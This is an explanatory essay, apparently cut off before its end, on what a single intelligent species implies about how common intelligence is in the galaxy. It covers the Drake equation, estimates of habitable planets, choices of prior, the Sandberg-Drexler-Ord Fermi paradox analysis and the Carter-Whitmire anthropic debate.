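# Can one intelligent species tell us how common intelligence is in the galaxy?

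## One known intelligent species in a galaxy of planets

Humans are the only species we know of that has built radios, telescopes and rockets. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, many of them with planets, and people have long wondered how often a planet produces a comparable species. The answer depends partly on astronomy (how many planets are suitable) and partly on biology. But much of the disagreement is about probability, and in particular about what we can conclude from a single example.

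"Intelligent species" here means one that reaches roughly human technology, so crows, dolphins and microbes do not count.

One known case proves that intelligence is possible but leaves its frequency almost entirely unknown. Angerhausen (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, a statistical study of future searches for life on other planets, calls it "exceedingly challenging" to infer how common life is from Earth alone. Intelligence can only be rarer than life, so its frequency is even harder to infer. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, attribute the difficulty to having a sample of only one planet and to the fact that the people studying it could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence failed to appear.

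### Base rates, priors and a second-hand car

Suppose that 10 in every 100 used cars of a certain model have a bad gearbox. That 10% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined class of cases. A buyer can use it as her prior that a particular car of that model has a bad gearbox. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence comes in.

On the test drive the car makes a grinding noise. Bad gearboxes of this type grind 80% of the time, and good ones 10% of the time. These percentages are likelihoods, each the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Of 100 such cars, 8 have bad gearboxes that grind and 9 have good gearboxes that grind. The noise therefore raises the probability that this gearbox is bad from 10% to 8 in 17, or about 47%.

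The buyer also chose, perhaps without noticing, to count the car among all cars of its model. If she had counted it among former taxis of that model, she might have started from 30%. The group in which we count a case is called its reference class, and changing the reference class can change the answer even though the car is the same.

If we replace the cars with planets, the reference class is habitable planets, and the outcome is that a planet produces an intelligent species at some time. Unlike mechanics, who have opened thousands of gearboxes, we have examined only one inhabited planet, and we did not pick it at random.

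### Asking only the winners

A journalist wants to know how common it is to win a lottery, but she interviews only winners. She will find a success rate of 100% whether one ticket in ten pays out or one in ten million. Interviewing more winners will not help her.

Anyone who asks how common intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where observers exist.

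However, if the lottery's odds were terrible and the organisers had sold only a few tickets, there would probably be no winner, so one might think that finding a winner is evidence about the odds. In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) follow Daniel Whitmire in defending this view against the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that life on Earth should not change our estimate of the odds for other planets. Baak and Snoek grant, though, that a single data point supports only limited conclusions.

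### Three symbols and four ways of being alone

The base rate in dispute is p, the probability that a habitable planet ever produces an intelligent species. If the galaxy has N habitable planets, the expected number of such species is Np.

Suppose, for illustration, that N is one billion. If p is one in a thousand, the galaxy should produce about a million intelligent species. If p is one in a billion, the expected number, Np, is 1. If p is one in a trillion, Np is 0.001, so we should expect about one species in total among a thousand galaxies like ours. Members of that species would find themselves alone in their galaxy and wonder how typical they were.

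"We are alone" can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject slide between them:

- We know of no other intelligent species.
- No other intelligent species exists in the galaxy now.
- No other intelligent species has ever existed in the galaxy.
- No other intelligent species exists beyond the galaxy either.

We have no record of any other intelligent species in the galaxy. The claim that none exists now is much stronger, and nobody can check it directly. Light takes up to about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so if a species 50,000 light years away built its first transmitter 10,000 years ago, its signals would not have reached us yet. The claim that none has ever existed is stronger still, because a civilisation that flourished 300 million years ago and then died out would disprove it even if no others exist today.

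The claim that we are alone in the observable universe is much stronger than the claim that we are alone in the galaxy. Baak and Snoek use figures of 3 × 10¹¹ stars for the Milky Way and 2 × 10²² for the observable universe, a ratio of nearly 70 billion. If the number of habitable planets scales with the number of stars and p is the same everywhere, an Np of only 0.001 for our galaxy would imply about 70 million intelligent species in the observable universe, nearly all of them alone in their galaxies. We could therefore be alone in the galaxy even if the universe contains many other intelligent species. The phrase "alone in the galaxy" is also ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means now or ever.

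### The Drake equation

The best-known tool in this area mixes up "now" and "ever" for anyone who reads it quickly. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it down in 1961 to give the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence something to organise its discussion around. In its usual form it reads:

n = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

where n is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out detectable signals at a given time, and

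- R is the number of new stars that form in the galaxy each year;
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- n_e is the average number of planets with an environment suitable for life, for each star that has planets;
- f_l is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears;
- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligent life appears;
- f_c is the fraction of those that develop technology whose signals others could detect;
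- L is the number of years for which they go on emitting such signals.

Brewer and colleagues describe the fractions in the Drake equation as a chain of nested subsets. For example, the share of all people who were born in Sydney equals the share born in Australia times the share of those people born in Sydney. The Drake equation repeats that step several times. The multiplication is uncontroversial, but the inputs are a problem because one tiny factor is enough to make the whole product tiny. According to Baak and Snoek, the plausible ranges for the last four factors can span tens of orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

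If 60 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays five minutes, the shop holds five customers on average. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations present at once in the same way, by multiplying the number that arise each year by L, the average number of years they last. The result includes humanity, as Baak and Snoek insist, since none of the seven factors excludes us.

Np counts every intelligent species that the galaxy's habitable planets ever produce, however briefly each one lasts, so it doesn't include L. The single factor p replaces f_l, f_i and f_c. Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan also dropped L in 2016 to ask whether another technological species had *ever* arisen.

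The two counts can differ enormously. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, work through a galaxy with a million Earth-like planets, each of which produces exactly one technological civilisation at some point in a habitable period of 5 billion years. So Np is a million. Let each civilisation last 5,000 years, and the average number alive at any one time is

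1,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 1.

A typical civilisation in that galaxy has very few contemporaries, often none, but very many predecessors and successors. Rahvar and Rouhani use the calculation to argue that, if intelligence is common, our failure to meet anyone means that civilisations are short-lived. Their assumption that every Earth-like planet succeeds is extremely generous. They defend it by saying that evolution tends towards complexity, which is close to assuming the answer. Even without that defence, the calculation shows that the number of civilisations over a galaxy's history can be a million times the number that exist at any one time.

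### How many stars, and how many planets?

Astronomers can at least estimate N, one of the two quantities in Np. Even the stars are hard to count, because dust hides much of the galaxy and most stars are faint. Jeremy Darling, an astrophysicist at the University of Colorado Boulder, compares the job to counting the trees in a forest while standing inside it. The University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* (2025), which quotes him, gives an estimate of about 100 billion. *Inside the Eirenesphere* (2026), a study of habitable conditions below planets' surfaces, gives the commonly cited range of 100 to 400 billion and puts the share of G dwarfs, the Sun's type of star, at about 7%.

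The top of that range now looks doubtful. In *The Milky Way is a less massive galaxy*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) mapped the density of stars across the galactic disc and estimated the galaxy's total stellar mass at 26 billion Suns, less than half of an earlier standard estimate. About 20 billion of that is in living stars. Divided among 400 billion stars, it would average 0.05 of the Sun's mass each, below the roughly 0.08 needed to burn hydrogen. If the new estimate holds up, 100 billion is the better round number for the star count.

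The usual measure of planets is the number of rocky planets per star in the habitable zone, the range of orbits where a planet with an Earth-like atmosphere could keep liquid water on its surface. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)*, a science case for a planned NASA telescope, reports an estimate that about one star in five may have such a planet, which would mean 20 billion of them in the galaxy (Arney, Parenteau and colleagues, 2026).

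Published estimates of how many Sun-like stars have an Earth-like planet differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the evidence comes from NASA's Kepler telescope, which watched more than 150,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, explain why these data cannot settle the number. The Kepler team required three passes before it accepted a planet, and the observations covered 1,420 days, so no planet with a year longer than 710 days could qualify. Temperature changes in the spacecraft also produced false dimmings about every 372 days, which are hard to distinguish from the yearly dimming an Earth-like planet would cause. Researchers therefore have few reliable detections and extrapolate from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues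 (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, note that adding or removing a single candidate planet can change an estimate by a factor of two or three.

Estimates of the number of habitable-zone planets per star vary. The Kepler team's final analysis, which Fernandes and colleagues review, gave 0.37 to 0.60 planets per Sun-like star for a cautious definition of the habitable zone. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) gives 8.4% to 19.4%, depending on the width of the zone and the correction for companion stars that Kepler could not separate. For small red stars, *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (2026) gives about 0.14 ± 0.09 per star, from a survey whose sensitivity drops steeply in this region.

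A planet in the habitable zone may not be habitable. It may lack water, or a magnetic field, or plate tectonics, if those turn out to matter. Rahvar and Rouhani adopt a much stricter count from a 2024 study by Scherf and colleagues, who estimated that the whole galaxy has 250,000 Earth-like habitats, with an uncertainty range of 10,000 to about 7 million. By contrast, Wandel (2025) argues in *Exoplanets beyond the Conservative Habitable Zone* that planets which always turn the same face to their star could keep liquid water on the night side, in which case there may be more than one habitable planet per star.

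| What counts as habitable | Implied N, for 100 billion stars |
|---|---|
| Strict Earth-like habitats, as adopted by Rahvar and Rouhani | 10,000 to 7 million (their source's own total) |
| Earth-sized, in the habitable zone of a G dwarf, at the rates in *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* | 0.6 to 1.4 billion |
| Rocky, in the habitable zone of any star, from Arney and colleagues | about 20 billion |
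| Including night-side water, from Wandel | more than 100 billion |

The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, and most of that range comes from the definition of "habitable" rather than from telescope observations. This is the taxi problem again. Suppose that intelligence needs a large moon, and that one planet in ten has one. An astronomer who excludes the moonless planets divides N by ten but also multiplies p by ten, so Np stays the same. This is because she has removed only planets that could not produce intelligence. Someone who takes N from a generous list and p from a strict one will overestimate the number of civilisations by a factor of ten.

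We cannot find the value of p by choosing a different list. Billions of planets may be suitable for life, yet we see no civilisation but our own. This is why people so often bring up the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever makes it improbable that a lifeless planet leads to a civilisation visible across space. The filter is early if it comes before our stage, for instance at the origin of life, and late if we have yet to face it.

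## Estimating the probability before counting ourselves

Nobody knows p to within dozens of powers of ten, so until we bring in evidence, our estimate of Np depends mostly on the prior we choose for p. Our own existence is the most obvious evidence, but people disagree about how to use it. For now, we set it aside and suppose that we know the galaxy's astronomy and chemistry but have not yet looked for inhabitants, including ourselves.

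The obvious way to express ignorance of p is to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. If N is again one billion, Np is below 1 only if p is below one in a billion, which has a one in a billion chance under a uniform prior. Under this prior, the average value of Np is 500 million, and there is a 99.9% chance that the galaxy produces more than a million intelligent species, because p only has to exceed one in a thousand.

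This confidence comes from the uniform prior, not from evidence. The prior puts 90% of its weight on values of p between 0.1 and 1, so it practically rules out the tiny values that would leave a galaxy empty. Uniform distributions are still used, though not always for p. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), a simulation study, uses random sampling instead of single guesses, but it draws its extinction rates for life, for intelligence and for spacefaring species uniformly between 0 and 1.

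### How best guesses hide an empty galaxy

Most people who use the Drake equation pick a single best guess for each factor, rather than a distribution, and multiply the guesses. The result is often a large number of civilisations, which seems to conflict with the lack of any sign of them. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

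Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the conflict comes from the multiplication of best guesses. They begin with a toy example. Let the probability that intelligence arises around a given star be the product of nine factors. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is

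0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations. The probability that every star fails is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(100 billion) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each factor were 0.1, an empty galaxy would be extremely unlikely, but we don't know that each one is. Sandberg and colleagues had a computer draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine results, and check whether the galaxy was empty. They repeated this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs.

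The two answers differ so much because a factor can be at most twice its best guess but can be any number of times smaller. One draw in ten is below 0.02. If three of the nine factors are 0.02 and the other six are 0.1, the product is 125 times smaller than the best guess, and the expected number of civilisations drops from 100 to 0.8. The median run has only about nine civilisations, but the average is still 100 because a minority of runs produce thousands.

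Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog review of the paper, makes the same point with a coin flip. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but nobody should be astonished to find none.

### The full model

Sandberg and colleagues then do the same with the Drake equation itself. For six of the seven factors they use a log-uniform distribution, which gives each tenfold range the same probability. A factor between 0.001 and 1, for example, is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1.

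| Factor | Distribution in the 2018 model |
|---|---|
| R, new stars per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f_p, stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e, suitable planets per such star | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l, suitable planets with life | calculated from a rate that spans some 200 powers of ten |
| f_i, living planets with intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c, intelligent species that become detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
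| L, years for which they stay detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The origin of life gets different treatment. Sandberg and colleagues model it as a chemical event that occurs at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable material, over a period t. The expected number of origins on a planet is λVt, and the probability of at least one is

f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt).

They then estimate how uncertain each part is. The period t could be anything from 10 million years, if life can start only during some rare geological episode, to 10 billion years, a range of three powers of ten. The volume V could be most of an ocean or a few thin films where the right molecules are concentrated. They allow at least 20 powers of ten for that.

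The rate λ is far more uncertain. Their guide is a thought experiment about proteins, chains that must fold into a particular shape to work. If a moderately long chain tried shapes at random, it would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly only because evolution has favoured chains that do. There was no evolution before life began, so the first living system may have required a similarly hopeless random search, or some unknown chemistry may have made it easy.

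Altogether they put the uncertainty in λVt at 200 powers of ten or more. They represent it by a bell curve over the powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. About two thirds of draws from this curve fall between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁵⁰ origins per planet. In half the draws, life appears on most suitable planets. In nearly all the others, life is so rare that the galaxy is empty regardless of the remaining six factors.

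The average number of civilisations in the galaxy comes out at 27 million and the median at 0.32. The probability of being alone in the galaxy is 52%, and the probability of being alone in the observable universe is 38%. (Baak and Snoek got 48% and 26% when they re-ran the model, which is roughly what one would get by reading the standard deviation of 50 in natural-logarithm units, equal to about 22 powers of ten.)

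In these figures, "alone" in the galaxy means that the expected number of civilisations, n in the Drake equation, is below one, and "alone" in the observable universe means that the expected number per galaxy is below 10⁻¹⁰. This is an approximation, because a galaxy with an expected number of exactly 1 still has a 63% chance of containing at least one civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues accept it because the exact calculation differed by only about 1% in the case they checked.

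The 52% also applies only to being alone *now*, because the Drake equation includes L, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable. To estimate whether the galaxy *ever* produces a civilisation, we can combine the paper's distributions for f_l, f_i and f_c, whose product is p, with a billion habitable planets. The probability that Np is below 1 is then about 45%, a little lower than 52% because short-lived civilisations also count.

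Readers who distrust the 200 powers of ten can look at the paper's other calculation, which uses only other people's guesses. Published estimates of n run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them exceed 100. Any one of that 64%, taken alone, would make an empty galaxy almost impossible. Sandberg and colleagues split the estimates into their separate factors, drew a value for each factor at random from the published ones, and multiplied. The median was 100 civilisations, but there was a 30% chance that n was below one and a 10% chance of being alone in the observable universe. The published estimates therefore disagree widely enough that an empty galaxy would be unsurprising.

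### Log-uniform and log log priors

A uniform prior on p and a log-uniform prior on p both seem to express complete ignorance, but they give very different answers. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, explains that a distribution that is flat in one quantity is not flat in that quantity's logarithm. So we have to decide whether we are ignorant about p itself or about its order of magnitude.

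There is a decent argument for spreading the prior evenly over orders of magnitude. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses such a log-uniform prior for the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and notes that the product of many modestly uncertain factors tends to be uncertain by many orders of magnitude, as it was in the toy example.

But a log-uniform prior needs a lower limit, and the answer depends on it. Consider p in a galaxy with a billion habitable planets. If p can be anything from 10⁻¹² to 1, three of the twelve powers of ten lie below one in a billion, so the chance that Np is below 1 is 25%. If p can go down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance is 91%. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2014 that we have no reason to choose any particular lower limit, and that we are therefore probably alone in the observable universe.

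Lacki objects that someone who reasons like this can never learn otherwise. Suppose she allows p to be as low as one divided by a 1 with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros after it. A survey of ten billion planets then reports one civilisation, with only a one in 10⁹⁰ chance that the report is a glitch. She would still give odds of about ten billion to one that p is far lower than the survey suggests. No real survey could be nearly that reliable, if only because the astronomers might be lying or hallucinating.

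Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions a planet must meet. If there are k independent conditions and each holds half the time, then p = 2⁻ᵏ. Ten conditions make p about one in a thousand, and a hundred make it about 10⁻³⁰. Optimists think few conditions matter, while pessimists think thousands do. He proposes treating the order of magnitude of k as the unknown, so the range from 10 to 100 conditions gets about as much weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. Since k is proportional to the logarithm of p, this is a log log prior.

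It still needs a lower limit, but the result is much less sensitive to the choice. With a limit based on the number of possible genomes, Lacki gets an 18% chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe. With the smallest limit that he thinks physics allows, the chance is still 1.4%, which ordinary evidence could overcome. The weak point is the assumption that a planet must meet every condition on a fixed list. If evolution can reach intelligence by many routes, a planet that fails one condition may succeed another way, and counting conditions will underestimate p. Lacki acknowledges that many details of a planet may not matter, and that biology may tend towards similar results from different starting points.

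### The dissolving compound

In 1968 the physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined testing whether an unknown compound dissolves in water, using a long row of beakers. Before trying it, we should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly every beaker or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half of them only if the small differences in temperature and pressure across the laboratory were just enough to change the result, which would be a strange coincidence.

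Kipping and Lewis (2025), in *Do SETI optimists have a fine-tuning problem?*, replace the beakers with Earth-like planets and the dissolving with the origin of life. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They extend the argument to complex life and technological species. On this view, p is probably near 0 or near 1, and a moderate value such as 0.3 would need special justification. A graph of such a prior is bowl-shaped, high at both ends and low in the middle. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one in 1932, proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], and Jaynes preferred a gentler version, proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)].

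Kipping and Lewis also derive Haldane's bowl from a population model. Let r be the rate at which technological species arise at an empty site divided by the rate at which they die out at an occupied one. When births and deaths balance, the fraction of sites that are occupied is

F = r ÷ (1 + r).

If r is 0.001, about a thousandth of the sites are occupied, and if r is 1,000, nearly all are. Now suppose that r has a log-uniform prior from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰. F is between 10% and 90% only when r is between 1/9 and 9, which covers less than 5% of that range. Nearly all the probability goes to a galaxy that is almost empty or almost full. (F is the fraction of sites occupied at one time, so it is not p, although the same reasoning applies to both.)

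The coincidence is less strange for planets than for beakers, because the beakers in one laboratory are nearly identical, while rocky planets differ enormously in water, chemistry and climate. If half of them lacked some essential ingredient, a moderate p would need no fine-tuning. Kipping and Lewis reply that even a wide range of conditions need not include the point where the outcome switches, since we have no idea where that point is. This is a fair reply, but it weakens as the range gets wider.

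Intelligence also takes more than one step to evolve. Suppose the argument applies separately to the origin of life, to complex cells and to intelligence, and each fraction is equally likely to be near 0 or near 1. Then p is near 1 only if all three fractions are, which has a probability of one in eight. So the probability that p is near 1 rather than near 0 depends on how many steps we choose to count.

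Finally, "near 0" is too vague for our purposes. A p of one in 100,000 is near 0, and it would give a galaxy with a billion habitable planets 10,000 intelligent species. Jaynes's and Haldane's bowls look much alike on paper, but they disagree completely about how much probability lies below one in a billion:

| Prior on p | Chance that Np is below 1, if N is one billion |
|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 in a billion |
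| Jaynes's bowl | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 1 | 25% |
| Haldane's bowl, cut off 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from each end | about 45% |
| Log log, with Lacki's genome limit | about 86% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 91% |

Kipping and Lewis see no clear reason to prefer Jaynes's version to Haldane's, and they think nothing we know sets a lower limit. The table shows how much depends on these two judgements. It contains no observations beyond the assumed value of N.

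### Objections to the 2018 model

The same worry applies to Sandberg and colleagues, and the most common complaint about their paper is that they chose the ranges that gave the result. Nearly all of the effect comes from f_l. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still got a 41% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance of being alone in the observable universe.

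If we instead treat f_l like f_i, as log-uniform from 0.001 to 1, the chance of being alone in the galaxy falls to about one in four. The chance of being alone in the observable universe falls to zero, because even with every factor at its lowest value, n is 10⁻⁸, which is above the 10⁻¹⁰ threshold. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reuses much of the 2018 model but refits the uncertain part to match the literature-based calculation without its tail of very low values, which removes most of what the argument depends on.

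The wide range for f_l may not be justified. The protein analogy is loose, since early life may have relied on catalysts or kinds of self-organisation that we have yet to discover. The method is also lopsided, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so adding uncertainty mostly adds scenarios in which the galaxy is empty. If chemists proposed a new route to life of unknown effectiveness, a careless modeller might widen the range for f_l and conclude that life was less likely, even though an additional route can't lower the probability of life.

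Sandberg and colleagues respond that they are asking whether present science rules out extremely low values of f_l, not trying to estimate f_l itself. Present science does not rule them out. They chose a high centre for the distribution to make their own case harder, and they report that raising it another ten orders of magnitude changes little. They also kept f_i to the narrow range found in the literature, although they think it deserves a much wider one because life elsewhere might, for instance, get stuck with a genetic system too rigid or too unstable to produce anything complex.

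This defence seems right about the main claim, but the 52% figure deserves less weight. It is close to 50% largely because the authors centred λVt on one origin per planet, so half the draws fell on each side. They say it is "highly unclear" where the centre should go.

The calculation from published guesses avoids this choice, but its low tail comes from a few very low estimates. The bootstrap interval for the chance that we are alone in the observable universe runs from 0.2% to 20%. This interval measures how much the answer depends on which estimates happen to be in the sample.

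Combining different writers' guesses can also count the same obstacle twice. If one writer allows for the need for a large moon in n_e and another does so in f_l, a draw that combines the first writer's n_e with the second's f_l lowers the estimate twice for the same reason. The more general objection is that the model treats the factors as independent.

Dependence between the factors can make a very small product more or less likely. If two factors are independent and each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001, there is a 25% chance that their product is as low as one in a million. If they are always high or low together, the chance is 50%, and if one is always high when the other is low, it is zero. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlations can change what we should infer about the Great Filter. Sandberg and colleagues tested two sources of correlation, the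 spread of life from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and found modest effects. Our errors about different factors could still be correlated. For example, if biochemistry is more versatile than we think, we might have underestimated both f_l and f_i.

A different complaint is that there was no paradox to dissolve, because everyone already knew that one of the factors might be tiny. Slate Star Codex replies that many well-qualified people treated the paradox as a serious puzzle and proposed all sorts of strange explanations for it, which would be odd if they had known. The large number of published estimates above 100 supports this reply. But the paper removes the puzzle only for people who accept that p might be extremely small. Anyone with good independent reasons to think that intelligence arises easily still has to explain why we see no other civilizations.

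The blog review also concludes that "there aren't very many aliens", which the paper does not support. Sandberg and colleagues explicitly deny having shown that we are alone. Their 52% rests on ignorance of p and does not yet take the silence into account; they do that in a separate step, which raises the figure. They have shown that nobody can rule out a small p, but nobody has produced evidence that p is small.

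The difference matters because a discovery can quickly remove ignorance. Suppose chemists proved tomorrow that life capable of complex evolution starts on practically every suitable planet. We could then set f_l to 1 and leave the other six distributions unchanged. Nothing in the sky would have changed, but our estimated chance of being alone in the galaxy would fall from 52% to about 10%, and in the observable universe from 38% to zero.

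## What our own existence adds

The estimates so far leave out our own existence, the one fact that everybody accepts. Some writers think it is worthless as evidence about p, and others think it nearly settles the question. A small example makes these views easier to compare.

Suppose again that the galaxy has a billion habitable planets (N = 10⁹), and that p can take only three values:

- 10⁻³, so the galaxy produces about a million intelligent species ("common");
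- 10⁻⁹, so it produces about one ("borderline");
- 10⁻¹⁵, so there is about one species for every million galaxies ("rare").

Each value starts with a probability of one third. Then we take into account that we exist.

### Carter's argument

In 1983, Brandon Carter argued that our existence should not change the three probabilities. He was writing about the origin of life, but the same reasoning applies to intelligence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis. Anyone who asks how easily life starts must live on a planet where it did start. Carter therefore set the likelihood of life on Earth to 1 whether life is easy or hard to start, so each prior is multiplied by 1 and stays the same.

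In *Abiogenesis*, which attacks the argument, Whitmire (2022) credits Francis Crick with making the same point two years before Carter. Brewer (2008) explains in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

### Whitmire's objection

Whitmire agrees that we had to find ourselves on an inhabited planet, but he denies that this makes the likelihood 1. Everything we already know is certain in one sense, and if we put that certainty into Bayes' theorem, no known fact could support a theory. Yet astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and they rightly counted it as evidence for his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour described this difficulty, now called the problem of old evidence, in 1980.

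Whitmire borrows Glymour's example of a coin that lands heads three times. Before the tosses, the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The probability of three heads is 1/8 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed coin, so the result lowers the probability that the coin is fair from 1/2 to 1/9. We would learn nothing from the tosses if we gave three heads a probability of 1 in both cases because they had already happened. Whitmire argues that we should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

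To get a number, he compares how long chemistry typically takes to produce life with how long a planet stays habitable. These timescales depend on unrelated physics, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar. As a check, he looks at about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, whose half-lives have nothing to do with the Earth's orbit, and finds only 38 with a half-life within a factor of ten of one year. So life probably either is easy, typically taking much less time than a planet has, or is hard, typically taking much more.

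In the 2022 paper he used this to set the priors, with "easy" close to 1 and "hard" close to 0, and concluded that life on Earth-like planets is not rare. That conclusion was already in the priors. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, corrects the mistake and moves the numbers into the likelihoods. Life on Earth is now nearly certain if life is easy, and has a probability below 1/10 if life is hard. With equal priors, the probability that life is easy is more than

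1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

The method has a far stronger effect on our example. Before anything had happened on Earth, the probability that this particular planet would produce an intelligent species was p. The three likelihoods are therefore 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁵, and the hypothesis that intelligence is common ends up with a probability of 0.999999.

Whitmire is right that knowing a fact does not give it a likelihood of 1, but Carter's argument doesn't assume that it does. The argument assumes only that nobody on a lifeless planet can report that life failed to arise there, whereas the person who tossed the coin could have seen tails.

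In a thought experiment, a machine in each of a million empty rooms tosses a coin three times and creates a person only if all three tosses land heads. Either all the coins are fair or all are two-headed. You find yourself in one of the rooms. About 125,000 people exist if the coins are fair and a million if they are two-headed, so somebody was going to be there in either case.

If you had been asleep in your room and the machine had woken you only after three heads, you should clearly favour two-headed coins over fair ones by 8 to 1, because you could have stayed asleep. This is much less clear if the machine created you after the three heads. Whitmire treats the early Earth like the sleeper, because it already existed and could have failed to produce intelligent life. Carter's defenders reply that we, unlike the early Earth, did not exist beforehand.

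In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) describe a different sleeper. Someone draws balls from an urn of red and white ones and wakes the sleeper only when the first white ball appears. The sleeper will wake eventually whether the urn is nearly all white or nearly all red, so when he wakes he learns only that it contains at least one white ball.

Whitmire's favourite analogy is his own conception. He supposes that a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If equal numbers of couples use contraception and go without, a child is about 99% likely to have parents who used none. This is correct because both kinds of couple exist in the same world, and those who use no contraception have nearly all the children. Whitmire's easy and hard hypotheses, however, each apply to every Earth-like planet, so the matching comparison is between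 a world where all couples conceive easily and a world where all of them struggle. He offered such a version in 2025, but it is much less intuitive because both worlds contain children who can ask the question.

### At least one species somewhere

However, Carter's likelihood can't be exactly 1 for every p. If p were so small that the universe would almost certainly contain no intelligent observers, our existence would be very surprising. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, includes this exception in his description of the standard view. On that view, our existence does not count against a theory that life is rare, as long as the theory makes it very likely that at least one intelligent observer exists.

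That suggests a better likelihood, the probability that at least one planet succeeds. A single planet fails with probability 1 − p. If the planets are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

likelihood = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If Np, the expected number of intelligent species, is well above 1, the likelihood is practically 1 and Carter is right. If Np is well below 1, the likelihood is about equal to Np, so a hypothesis with an Np of one millionth has a likelihood about a million times lower than one with an Np well above 1.

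For the billion planets in our galaxy, the likelihoods are:

- common: 1 − e^(−1,000,000), which is practically 1;
- borderline: 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63;
- rare: about 0.000001.

Since the priors are equal, we divide each likelihood by the sum of the likelihoods, 1.63, which gives posteriors of about 0.61, 0.39 and 6 × 10⁻⁷. We seem to have almost ruled out the rare hypothesis without any astronomical observations.

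Balbi and Lingam do a similar calculation for the probability that life starts on a habitable planet, also counting only planets in the Milky Way. With a log-uniform prior that goes down to 10⁻¹⁵, the existence of life on Earth raises the 95% lower bound on that probability from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁷ if the galaxy has ten million habitable planets, and to 0.015 if it has only ten. Life therefore seems to start more easily if there are fewer habitable planets. With a prior that strongly favours tiny values, though, the bound stays close to 10⁻¹⁵ in all these cases, and Balbi and Lingam emphasise that the prior matters more than the evidence.

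### Why this galaxy has no special claim

The result also depends on counting only planets in the Milky Way, and there is no good reason to do that.

A reporter hears about a lottery winner and travels to his village, where 500 people each bought one ticket. She reasons that if the odds were one in ten million, a village this small would almost certainly have no winner, so the odds must be much better. This is a mistake because she went to the village only after learning that a winner lived there. The number of tickets that matters is the number sold in the whole country.

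We are in the Milky Way for the same sort of reason. We would have called whichever galaxy we evolved in "our galaxy", and nobody picked this one in advance and then checked whether it was inhabited.

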